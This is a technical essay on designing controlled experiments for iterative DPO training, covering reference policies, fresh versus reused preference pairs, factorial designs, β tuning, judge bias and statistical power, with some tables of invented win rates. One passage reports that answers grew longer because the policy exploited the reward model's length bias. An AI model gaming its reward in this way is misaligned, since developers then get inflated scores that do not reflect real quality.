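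The collapse is surprising, because a fixed reference should restrain training more than one that moves at every step. The pair weights may explain it. They stay at 0.5 when the reference moves at every step but vary widely when it is fixed, so some batches produce much larger gradients than others. The team also found that faster training made collapse more likely, so a lower learning rate might have kept the fixed-reference run stable.

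The optimizer settings make this explanation more plausible. Adam normally cancels most differences in gradient size, except when the constant epsilon in its denominator is large compared with the gradients. On math, the team set epsilon to 0.0001 and capped the norm of the whole gradient at 1. Spread over 8 billion parameters, a gradient at the cap has a typical size of about 0.000011 per parameter, a ninth of epsilon. The updates were therefore nearly proportional to the gradient. The arms shared a learning rate but probably took steps of different sizes, except where the cap gave their gradients the same norm. The team had raised epsilon because DPO runs with a smaller value often diverged.

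Updating the generator and reference every 100 steps worked as well as updating them every step, so the gain doesn't require continuous updates. GRPO reached 58.1 with fresh answers and a fixed reference, so fresh answers can produce a gain of this size without a moving reference, at least with a different loss and a very weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.001). The team also tested an extra loss term like the one Pang and colleagues used and saw no benefit. The probability of the better answers had not fallen much in these runs, so the term had little to correct.

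The errors reported for the math scores, 1.1 to 1.6 points on Math500, include variation between sampled solutions but not between training runs.

### A cleaner comparison on open-ended tasks

In the experiments on open-ended instructions, every arm kept the starting model as its reference and used the same optimizer settings, and all the DPO arms had β = 0.01. Online DPO still beat offline DPO, 62.8 to 39.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and 50.4 to 38.2 on Arena-Hard. With an older GPT-4 judge, the AlpacaEval 2 gap was larger, 83.1 to 53.2. Because the reference stayed fixed and each arm was one continuous run, neither a moving reference nor restarts of the learning rate or optimizer can explain these gains.

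Some items on the checklist still differ. Training lasted up to 1,500 steps with 32 prompts each, or 48 passes over the 1,000 prompts. If the offline arm reused one pair per prompt, it trained on the same 1,000 pairs up to 48 times, while the online arm trained on tens of thousands of different pairs. If the frozen generator wrote new answers on every pass, both arms had about the same number of different pairs. Repetition alone can cause overfitting. If it did here, more samples from the starting model would recover part of the online arm's lead.

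The shared settings may also have suited frequent updates better. With these settings, the team found an interval of 100 steps between updates too unstable to include. Offline DPO, the extreme case, never updates its generator and might have done better with its own settings.

Checkpoint selection is a smaller concern. For each arm, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest reward per unit of length on about 470 held-out prompts. This limits the effect of overfitting, but the arms may have stopped after different numbers of steps. The team used the same reward model to label the pairs and choose the checkpoints. The final scores came from other judges, which makes them more credible than a win rate from the training reward model. Answers grew longer during online training because the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length, and the length control on AlpacaEval 2 corrects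 for only part of that.

Lanchantin and colleagues also trained some models in two stages. Online DPO on conversation prompts gave a score of 62.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and a second stage on math problems raised it to 71.9, even though the new prompts had nothing to do with open-ended conversation. The team suspects that the benchmark contains enough math and code questions for the new training to help. But the second stage also used a new source of rewards, a β ten times as large, a moving reference and different optimizer settings, so the gain can't be attributed to iteration alone.

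### Other recipes

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which always prefers expert answers to the current model's own. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) compared online and offline training and proposed a modified loss for both. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used answers that had dissatisfied real users as the rejected answers. *GenLPO* (Kuang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied iterative DPO to models that generate driving videos.

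The table covers these recipes and several from earlier sections. It lists only documented items, so an item missing from a row may or may not have changed.

| Recipe | Documented changes between rounds | Documented constants |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding models (Yuan and colleagues) | Generator, judge, prompts | Rule for choosing pairs |
| SPIN (Chen and colleagues) | Rejected answers, starting weights, reference | Source of the preferred answers |
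| Iterative reasoning (Pang and colleagues) | Generator, starting weights, reference, sampling temperature in round three | Problems, answer key, β |
| *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* | Generator, reference, prompts | – |
| *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* | Policy, reward model | – |
| Online DPO in Humanline (Liu and colleagues) | Generator, starting weights, reference, batch of prompts | Reward model, β, rule for choosing pairs |
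| DRIFT (Wang and colleagues) | Preferred answers, starting weights | Rejected answers, β, learning rate, one pass per round |
| GenLPO (Kuang and colleagues) | Generator, starting weights, reference, number of steps | Real videos as the preferred examples, β |

Pang and colleagues are the source for the new prompts in self-rewarding models.

### A moving reference can imitate fresh data

Humanline investigates why online training usually works better than offline training. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with offline DPO on about 10,000 existing pairs, and with online DPO in 12 rounds of 1,024 prompts. The same reward model labelled both sets of pairs. Offline DPO scored 18.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and online DPO scored 25.0.

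These arms differ in more than the age of their answers. The online arm loaded each round's reference from the latest checkpoint, while the offline arm kept the same reference throughout. The online arm also had half the learning rate and half the gradient cap. It drew on 22% more prompts to make up for pairs the team discarded because their answers had nearly equal rewards. This kept the number of pairs about the same, but the online arm's pairs covered a wider range of prompts.

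A more informative third arm used the offline pairs with the same β, learning rate and gradient cap as offline DPO, but changed the loss in two ways. The reference lagged the policy by one step, and the software limited how far each token's log-ratio could move the loss. This arm scored 24.8, almost the same as online DPO, without any new answers. When the team tested the two changes separately, the moving reference accounted for most of the improvement but didn't match online DPO by itself. Adding both changes to online DPO raised its score by only 1.9 points.

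The third arm shows that changes to the loss can produce nearly the same gain from old answers as the 6.9 points between the offline and online scores, so those two scores alone don't establish that fresh answers caused the whole gain. On open-ended tasks, Lanchantin and colleagues found a large gain from fresh answers with a fixed reference. The two results are compatible if either change can help and their benefits overlap. In that case, a comparison that changes both can't show how much each contributes without arms that change each one alone.

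The Humanline experiments give less guidance on how to update the reference. The Humanline paper reports that replacing it every 1,024 steps, in the style of TR-DPO, worked much worse than its own schedule. But one pass over 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes only about 313 steps. If the interval refers to optimizer steps, the reference would never have changed in a run of that length.

### Gains that come before the first round

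DRIFT keeps its settings unusually constant between rounds. Wang and colleagues trained for one pass per round with the same β and learning rate, and say that only the data and the starting checkpoint changed. Their algorithm freezes the reference and has no step that replaces it. But if they used the default in common DPO software, each round's reference was that round's starting checkpoint.

The overall gain still has several causes. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 without length control rose from 37.7% to 46.6% after two rounds. Before round one, the team gave the model a warm start on 491 pairs in which a revised answer had satisfied a user. That stage alone raised the win rate to 42.7%, which accounts for more than half of the total gain. On WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, the warm start contributed only 0.5 points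 of the 3.0-point gain.

Pair construction explains much of DRIFT's lead over ordinary iterative DPO. In the main comparison, the baseline generated its preferred answers from a prompt that included the user's complaint and an instruction to improve, and its rejected answers from a prompt without them. After two rounds, DRIFT led by 5.5 points on WildBench and 10.9 on AlpacaEval 2. When the complaint and instruction were removed from both methods, the leads shrank to 1.4 and 4.2 points. Between rounds one and two, the baseline's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 40.4% to 35.8% with this guidance but rose from 40.3% to 41.2% without it. The decline looks like harm from iteration, but changing how the pairs were written removed it.

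More data didn't always help either. The baseline's second-round WildBench score was 48.9 with about 4,000 pairs per round and 46.2 with about 11,000. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores were 56.6 and 51.4. Each round makes one pass over its pairs, so the larger dataset also meant more than twice as many gradient steps. The lower scores could be due to too much training or to the pairs themselves.

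For the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest reported gains on this dataset come from round one of the smaller-data setting. A second round in that setting lowered WildBench from 58.4 to 57.6 and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 48.8% to 46.8%. These results support DRIFT's method of constructing pairs more than the use of a second round. The 7-billion-parameter model gives better evidence for later rounds, because its WildBench score rose through round four of a longer run, reaching 52.5, before slipping to 51.2.

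The same experiments show how much SPIN depends on its preferred answers. Chen and colleagues used SPIN to raise a 7-billion-parameter SFT model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2. Continued SFT on the model's original dataset brought no improvement or made it worse, so more exposure to expert answers doesn't explain the gain. But when Wang and colleagues ran SPIN on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, its WildBench score fell from 49.1 after the warm start to 42.9 and then 37.9. They suspect that the fixed set of preferred answers became stale. A simpler explanation is that the newer model already wrote better answers than the ones SPIN pulls it towards, so every successful round would make it worse.

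### Rounds of unequal length

GenLPO shows how changing the number of steps per round can distort a curve over rounds. Kuang and colleagues trained for 200 steps in round one and 100 in each of three later rounds. They measured quality by the Fréchet video distance, which is lower when generated videos are more like real ones. For one of their two models, it fell from 94.8 to 82.6 in round one, then to 80.5, 78.8 and 78.2. Round one produced about three-quarters of the total improvement, but it also had 40% of the steps. Per 100 steps, the four rounds improved the distance by 6.1, 2.1, 1.7 and 0.6 points, so returns diminished, but less sharply than they appear to when plotted by round.

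The team also trained on a fixed set of pairs for the same total number of steps and reached 81.4. If that run matched round one for its first 200 steps, another 300 steps on the old pairs improved the distance by 1.2 points, compared with 4.4 points over the three later rounds. Extra training would then account for a little over a quarter of the later rounds' gain. The other 3.1 points are evidence for refreshing the pairs, but the main recipe also replaced the reference at steps 200, 300 and 400. Unless the fixed-pair run did the same, some of those points could come from the new references.

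## Designing a comparison in which one thing changes

When a round changes the reference, the answers and the starting weights together, no analysis of the final scores can separate their effects. Separating them takes extra training runs, which are easiest to plan before round two because they depend on checkpoints and answers that the developer has to save.

### One round or a whole chain

A comparison can test whether a moving reference helps in one round or over a whole chain of rounds. In a one-round comparison, every arm starts from the same checkpoint, π1, trains on the same pairs, and stops after round two. In a chain comparison, each arm follows its own reference rule for the whole run.

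Suppose one arm always uses π0 as the reference and the other always uses the previous round's model. Both use π0 in round one, so they can share π1 and the pairs sampled from it. In round two their references differ, so they end the round with different models. From round three onwards they also train on different pairs.

Those different pairs result from the choice of reference rule, so they count towards its effect if the question is which rule produces the better final model. They confound the comparison if the question is how much the reference's role in the loss contributes, because a model that was better after round two also wrote better answers for round three. To separate the two effects, the developer can save each chain's pairs and rerun each rule on the pairs from the other chain. The swap has to go both ways because each rule has some advantage on pairs that its own models wrote.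 If the moving reference produces the better model on both sets, better pairs can't be the whole explanation.

### Eight versions of round two

The three main ingredients of a one-round comparison are the data, the starting weights and the reference. Each can be old (from π0) or new (from π1), which makes eight combinations. Testing all eight is called a full factorial design, and each combination is a cell. The codes below give data, starting weights and reference in that order, with 0 for old and 1 for new. The win rates are invented.

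| Cell | Data | Starting weights | Reference | Win rate, invented | Equivalent recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Old | π0 | π0 | 55 | Round one repeated |
| 100 | New | π0 | π0 | 59 | Restart from π0 with fresh answers |
| 010 | Old | π1 | π0 | 56 | Round one continued |
| 001 | Old | π0 | π1 | 56 | Pre-DPO |
| 110 | New | π1 | π0 | 61 | Round two with a fixed reference |
| 101 | New | π0 | π1 | 60 | Restart from π0 with a new reference |
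| 011 | Old | π1 | π1 | 57 | Second round without fresh answers |
| 111 | New | π1 | π1 | 64 | Usual round two |

Most papers report only the scores after round one and round two. These correspond to cells 000 and 111, which differ in every ingredient.

Old data should be a new sample of answers from π0 to the same prompts that π1 answers, with the same number of samples, labeller, rule for choosing pairs and final number of pairs. If the developer reuses round one's pairs instead, the arms that start from π1 train on them a second time, so the old and new data also differ in repetition. A filter can also keep different prompts for the two generators. Restricting both datasets to prompts that yield a usable pair from each generator fixes this, but the results then apply only to those prompts.

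The design takes less work than eight full rounds because the eight cells share two labelled datasets, and scoring each dataset once with π0 and once with π1 gives every reference margin. Each cell should start with a fresh optimizer and use the same number of steps and learning-rate schedule.

### Two ways to divide the same gain

The gain from 55% to 64% is 9 points. The average effect of the data is 5 points, which is the mean of the four new-data cells (61%) minus the mean of the four old-data cells (56%). The last column below gives the average effect of each of the three ingredients, and the other columns show the effect of changing one ingredient in each setting of the other two.

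| Ingredient changed | Both others old | One other new (two cases) | Both others new | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 4 | 5 and 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Starting weights | 1 | 2 and 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Reference | 1 | 1 and 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The averages add up to 8.5 points. The remaining 0.5 is the three-way interaction, which measures how much the interaction between two ingredients depends on the third. It equals the sum of the four cells with an odd number of new ingredients minus the sum of the other four, all divided by 4. Two-way interactions cancel in the difference between cells 111 and 000.

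The total gain from cell 000 to cell 111 is 9 points. Changing one ingredient at a time from cell 000 gains 4, 1 and 1 points, which leaves 3 points unexplained. Restoring one old ingredient at a time from cell 111 loses 7, 4 and 3 points, which add up to 14, more than the total gain.

The estimates differ because the ingredients reinforce each other in this example. Fresh answers add 4 points to a model that otherwise repeats round one, and 7 to a model that already has the new weights and the new reference. Both numbers are correct, but the 4 is relevant to deciding what to add to a one-round recipe, and the 7 to deciding whether a full recipe can do without fresh answers. The average of 5 is a fair summary across settings, but it may not describe any setting a developer would use.

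Step-by-step ablations have the same ambiguity. If the data is changed first, then the weights, then the reference, they add 4, 2 and 3 points. In the reverse order, the reference adds 1 point, the weights 1 and the data 7. Varying one design choice at a time, as Wolf and colleagues did for iterated RLHF, requires fewer runs than testing every combination but can't detect such interactions.

Ingredients can also replace each other. In the Humanline experiments, Liu and colleagues gained 6.8 points from their modified DPO loss alone and 6.9 from fresh answers alone. If these gains were additive, the two changes together would have gained 13.6 points, but they gained only 8.8. If each score has a standard error near 1.35 points and the errors are independent, the shortfall of 4.9 has a standard error of 2.7. The overlap is likely but not certain, and the arms also differed in learning rate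 and gradient cap.

When a comparison leaves out one combination of settings, its conclusion depends on an assumption about the missing result. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that the ranking of training methods reversed between models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model had trained with LoRA adapters and the smaller one with full fine-tuning, so Li also ran LoRA on the smaller model. It made little difference there, with DPO scoring 16.0% with LoRA and 14.4% without. The available hardware could not support full fine-tuning of the larger model. Li's conclusion that size caused the reversal is plausible, but it assumes that LoRA would have mattered as little at 7 billion parameters.

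### What comes with new data

Changing the generator alters several properties of the pairs, even when the prompts, labels and number of pairs stay the same. The answers may be closer to what the policy would write, but they may also be better, longer or less varied.

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) varied only the source of the pairs in one-round DPO. On-policy answers came from the SFT model and off-policy answers from a pool of other models. Each arm made one pass over the same number of pairs. With UltraFeedback prompts, a Tulu 3 model scored 15.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with on-policy data and 14.2% with off-policy data. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 27.3% and 27.9%, respectively. Mixing the sources gave higher scores than either source alone, 20.6% for the Tulu 3 model and 29.4% for Llama.

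Results may differ more between tasks than the small overall gap suggests. With on-policy data, the Llama model scored 5.7 points higher on mathematics and 7.0 higher on coding, and 2.9 lower on creative writing and 3.3 lower on recommendations. But each category contains only part of the benchmark's 805 prompts, and a category with 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 5 points per arm, so the individual differences are weak evidence.

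The quality of the answers can matter more than which model wrote them. In *InCo-DPO* (2025), a Mistral base model learned more from pairs written by a much stronger 72-billion-parameter Qwen model than from its own, while instruction-tuned models learned more from their own answers. In iterative training, π1's answers are usually both fresher and better than π0's. To separate freshness from quality, a developer can draw more samples per prompt from π0 until its winning answers have the same average reward as π1's. The losing answers may still differ in reward, so they need to be checked too.

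The value of new data also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for two rounds and tried every order of on-policy and off-policy data. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Round one | Round two | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B SFT | Phi-2 |
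|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 36.4 | about 22 | 5.7 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 44.5 | about 19 | 5.6 |

In round one, Zephyr scored 7 points higher with off-policy data than with on-policy data. On-policy data was better by 9.5 points in round two, after an off-policy first round. A one-round experiment on the SFT model would therefore have led to the wrong choice of data for round two. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers to learn what people prefer, and later high-quality answers to refine its behavior.

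Two arms with the same first round start the second round from the same checkpoint, so the difference between them after the second round is the effect of that round's data. The difference between two on-policy rounds and two off-policy rounds is the cumulative effect of the data across both rounds. In both comparisons, the starting weights and the reference policy change together from one round to the next, so these experiments can't separate their effects.

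### Control arms for longer runs

A factorial design for three rounds would have too many cells, but a few control arms can test the most likely alternative explanations for a gain over T rounds.

| Control arm | Data | Reference and β | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong round | π0's answers | π0, with β/T | Weaker regularization |
| One long round | π0's answers | π0, with the original β | More training |
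| Fixed reference, falling β | New answers each round | π0, with β/t in round t | Weaker regularization, with fresh answers |

The single-round arms should run for as many steps as all T rounds combined. The long round at the original β also shows what happens without restarting the learning rate and optimizer. If this arm matches the full recipe, the gain didn't require fresh answers or new references.

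In theory, the strong round has the same optimum as the whole moving-reference chain. If it matches the chain in practice, there is little reason to generate new answers. If it falls short, the cause is still unclear, because a strong round depends on the few good answers that π0 happens to produce. Either new answers or a larger sample from π0 could have supplied more of them.

The arm with a falling β is the most useful one for a question about the reference. If the full recipe runs three rounds at β = 0.1, this arm uses β = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.033 and copies everything else, including sampling from its own latest model. The exact optimum in round t is

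π0·exp(r/(β/t)) = π0·exp(t·r/β),

which is also where a moving reference at constant β would be after t exact rounds. If the moving reference still does better, a weaker penalty is unlikely to be the reason, and the path that training takes becomes the better explanation.

The two arms do take different paths. A pair whose margin grew by 10 nats in round one starts round two with a weight of 0.50 under a moving reference, 0.38 under π0 with the halved β, and 0.27 under π0 with the original β. Halving β therefore removes only part of the difference in pair weights.

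The equivalence also requires the judge to stay the same across rounds, because a moving reference adds up the rewards from all rounds, while a fixed one keeps only the latest. If the judge changes between rounds, this arm no longer isolates the effect of the reference.

### Tuning β and comparing at equal KL

The best β depends on the reference, so each arm needs its own search for β. A fair search tries the same number of values in each arm, chooses among them by the same rule, and continues past the edge of the range if the best value lies there. The learning rate also needs a separate search in each arm if an arm changes the size of the gradients.

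Default settings can determine the result of a comparison. Li tested 20 variants of DPO on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without tuning them individually. SimPO finished last, 11.5 points behind DPO. But Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1, about a twenty-fifth of its typical value. At that setting, a pair's weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.60 as the better answer's lead grows from zero to one nat per token, so pairs the model has learned count almost as much as pairs it hasn't. The deficit may be due more to β than to SimPO itself, although SimPO ranked first at the same setting with the 7-billion-parameter model.

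Tuning biases the reported result when developers report the same score they used to pick the winner. Suppose five values of β are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent standard error of 1.8 points. The highest of the five will be about 2 points too high on average. If only one arm was tuned this way, it gains an average lead of about 2 points by chance. Developers should choose β on one set of prompts and report results on another.

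Even well-tuned arms may end at different distances from π0. To compare quality at equal distance, the developer saves several checkpoints per run, estimates each checkpoint's KL divergence from π0 using answers it generates, and plots quality against KL. Wolf and colleagues compared true reward this way, grouping checkpoints from all seeds into intervals of KL. The comparison is meaningful only over the range of KL that the curves share, because extending a curve beyond its last checkpoint would require guessing when over-optimization begins.

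An objection to this method is that KL is itself an outcome of training. In another invented example, a fixed reference ends at 8 nats with a win rate of 61%, and a moving reference ends at 12 nats with 64%. The moving-reference run had a win rate of 61.5% when it passed 8 nats, so its lead is 3 points at the end of training and 0.5 at equal KL. If the moving reference helps because it lets the policy reach a higher KL, the equal-KL comparison removes most of the benefit it was supposed to measure.

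Comparing the two runs at 8 nats also means comparing models at different stages of training. One run reaches 8 nats midway, while its learning rate is still high, and the other reaches it at the end. The two policies may also have changed in different ways, for example if one mainly learned to write longer answers.

Both comparisons are still worth reporting. The tuned final scores show which recipe produces the better model, and the curves help explain why. In the invented example, the curves suggest that distance accounts for most of the lead. The developer can test this by lowering β until the fixed-reference arm also reaches 12 nats. If that arm's win rate stays well below 64% there, the moving reference has an advantage beyond the extra distance.

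### When eight runs are too many

Measuring the effect of the reference alone takes only two runs, cells 110 and 111. Both use fresh answers and continue training from π1, as most iterative recipes do, and they differ only in the reference. In the invented example, the moving reference adds 3 points. This number is most relevant to someone who already runs such a recipe and is deciding whether to replace π0 as the reference.

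Adding cells 010 and 011 gives four runs that cover every combination of old and new answers with the old and new reference, all starting from the weights of π1. Updating the reference then adds 1 point with old answers and 3 with new ones. Using new answers adds 5 points with the old reference and 7 with the new one. The developer can see whether the reference matters mainly in combination with new answers, but can't measure the effect of the starting weights.

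Another option is to run half of the full design, for example cells 100, 010, 001 and 111. This estimates the effect of all three ingredients, but each estimate mixes an ingredient's average effect with the interaction between the other two ingredients. In the example, the estimates are 5.5 for the data, 2.5 for the weights and 2.5 for the reference, compared with 5, 2 and 1.5 from all eight cells. The error is largest for the reference, which has the smallest effect. A half design is better for finding one dominant cause than for measuring a subtle one.

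Smaller models also save money, but their results may not hold for larger ones. A cautious compromise is to run all eight cells on a small model, then repeat the two or four most informative ones at the intended size.

### Judges, opponents and length

The models from all arms and rounds should be compared with the same baseline model, using the same stored answers from it. If each round's model is compared only with its predecessor, the baseline changes every round, so a 60% win rate in round three can't be compared directly with a 58% win rate in round two. If preferences are cyclic, each round's model could even beat the previous one without any overall progress.

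The opponent should also be about as strong as the arms being compared. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gain of 0.2 raises a win rate from 50% to 55%, but from 90% to only 91.7%. Sampling error is also smaller near 90%, but not by enough to compensate, so detecting the same reward gain takes about three times as many prompts. This compression of high win rates can also make two helpful ingredients appear to overlap when their effects on the reward add.

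The judge should not be the model that labelled the training pairs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 label preference pairs separately, trained a Mistral 7B model with DPO on each set of labels, and had both labellers judge both models. Each labeller tended to favour the model trained on its own labels, with a bias score of 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2. If a model's win rate averages 50% across the two judges, a score of 2.7% means a win rate of about 51.4% from its own labeller and about 48.6% from the other.

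The bias was much larger, 23.6% on average, when the judges had written answers for SFT instead of labelling pairs for DPO. It fell to 8.9% with a judge from the same series as the answer-writing model, and to 2.8% with one from an older series. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) makes the related point that a judge's agreement with a related model is not independent verification. If every arm learned from the same labeller, much of the bias cancels between arms, but it may not cancel between rounds, because the later model has trained on more of that labeller's preferences.

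The judge shouldn't know which model wrote an answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to score sets of story constraints that various models had selected. In a blind test, the judges did not favour their own selections. When the selections were labelled, the judges gave higher scores to those marked as their own and lower scores to those marked as another model's, whichever model had actually made them. Full answers also have a recognizable style, which removing the label doesn't hide.

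A second judge from another developer helps check the size of an effect, which can depend on the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues measured online DPO's lead over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and it was more than 6 points larger with an older GPT-4 judge than with GPT-4o. Each judge should also compare every pair of answers in both orders, since some judges favour answers in a particular position.

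The results should report answer length in its own column. A length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if the two answers had been equally long, but the estimate depends on a statistical model of the judge. Li and Khashabi also compared their arms within bands of similar answer length, which is easy to do and requires fewer assumptions. Like KL, length is an outcome of training, so if people want the extra detail, removing the effect of length removes part of the improvement.

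### How many prompts

A win rate p measured on n independent prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score. For a win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points. The difference between two unpaired arms has a standard error √2 times as large, about 2.5 points, so the difference must reach 4.9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

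Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real effect of a given size. To detect a difference d with 80% power, each arm needs about

n = 2·p(1 − p)·((1.96 + 0.84)/d)²

prompts, where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a difference of 2 points, d is 0.02 and n is 9,800. With 805 prompts the power is only about 12%. Most real 2-point gains would go undetected, and the few that reached significance would appear more than twice as large as they are.

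Pairing reduces the number of prompts needed. Because all arms answer the same prompts, the developer can subtract their scores prompt by prompt, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, with one answer per question, the paired difference typically had about the same standard error as a single model's score. If this also holds for win rates against a common opponent, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,900 prompts.

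Sampling several answers per prompt can help even more. Wang found that randomness in the sampled answers usually added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison needs a difference of 11 points for significance without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over many answers. The answers to one prompt are not independent observations, so the developer should average them first and then calculate the standard error across prompts.

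*evalci* (2026) provides paired tests for the output of common evaluation software. In a public comparison of several models, it found that a third of the gaps between adjacently ranked models were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The eight-cell design also involves multiple comparisons, since it yields three average effects and four interactions. Seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm, so the developer should name the main comparison before training and treat the others as exploratory.

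The formulas may still underestimate the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. In that case, a reported error of 1.8 points would actually be between 2.9 and 4.4. The paper's method includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to measure how often the procedure finds a false difference. In the factorial design, cell 000 can serve a similar purpose because it repeats the recipe that produced π1. Any consistent difference between cell 000's model and π1 suggests noise or an unintended change in the pipeline.

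### How many repeated chains

Testing on more prompts reduces uncertainty only about the models already trained, not about whether the same recipe would succeed again. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) gives an example from supervised fine-tuning. In the original run, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples improved the test score, and the confidence interval for the improvement excluded zero. When the team retrained with three new seeds, the average scores were flat across all training sizes.

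Scores can vary widely between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned one model with three different seeds and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. From the standard deviation of 4.4 points, they calculated that each arm would need about 11 seeds to detect a 6.3-point effect with 90% power, and about 40 to detect a 3.2-point effect. These seed counts are very uncertain because, even if scores are normally distributed, the three results are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 28 points.

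Li provides a larger sample for DPO, with five runs for each of the 20 variants. Ordinary DPO had an average accuracy of 49.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and no variant was significantly better after correction for multiple tests. Li interprets this as evidence that changes to the loss hardly matter, and says five seeds give 80% power to detect a 1-point effect. But with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the detectable difference is about 4 points for a single test and at least 5.5 after the correction. ORPO's average was 4.1 points above DPO's, and even that difference was not significant after the correction. The results therefore don't rule out useful gains of several points.

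The seed setting also needs checking. In Li's first experiments, the software never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the data, so three DPO runs with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%. *AQLoRA* (2026) reports that runs with the same seed varied as much as runs with different seeds, because some GPU operations were not deterministic. Comparing the order of the training data and the final parameters across runs would reveal both problems.

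A claim about the recipe in general requires more than repeating round two from a single π1. That π1 may be unusually good or already over-optimized, which would affect every repetition. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) avoids this problem by rerunning every training stage for each of three seeds and starting later stages from that seed's own checkpoints. In iterative DPO, each repetition should likewise begin with a new round one, including newly sampled answers, and then branch into the arms.

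Each repeated chain then supplies one difference between arms that share a π1. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) pairs runs this way to measure DPO's gain over SFT within each of five seeds. Sharing a seed number alone may do little to reduce the variation in these differences. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), two reinforcement learning methods ran with the same three seeds. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, higher than the 0.47 expected from independent runs. The new method's lead of 3.15 points was still significant.

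The number of prompts and the number of seeds have to increase together. Suppose the true difference is 2 points, each arm has a single run, and scores vary across training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. Even with 9,800 prompts, the power is about 24%, compared with 80% if training runs did not vary. If the standard deviation were 2.3 points, as in Li's DPO runs, an unpaired comparison would need about 20 runs per arm to reach 80% power, before counting the uncertainty from the prompts.

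A factorial design with five runs in each of its eight cells measures the average effects of the data, the starting weights and the reference in 40 runs. Each effect compares four cells with the other four, or 20 runs with 20, so the estimate is as precise as one from a two-arm comparison that uses all 40 runs to measure a single effect.

Few developers can carry out 40 runs, but going from three repeated chains to five helps a lot. To be significant at the 5% level, the average paired difference must exceed 2.5 times the standard deviation of the differences with three pairs, but only 1.2 times with five.
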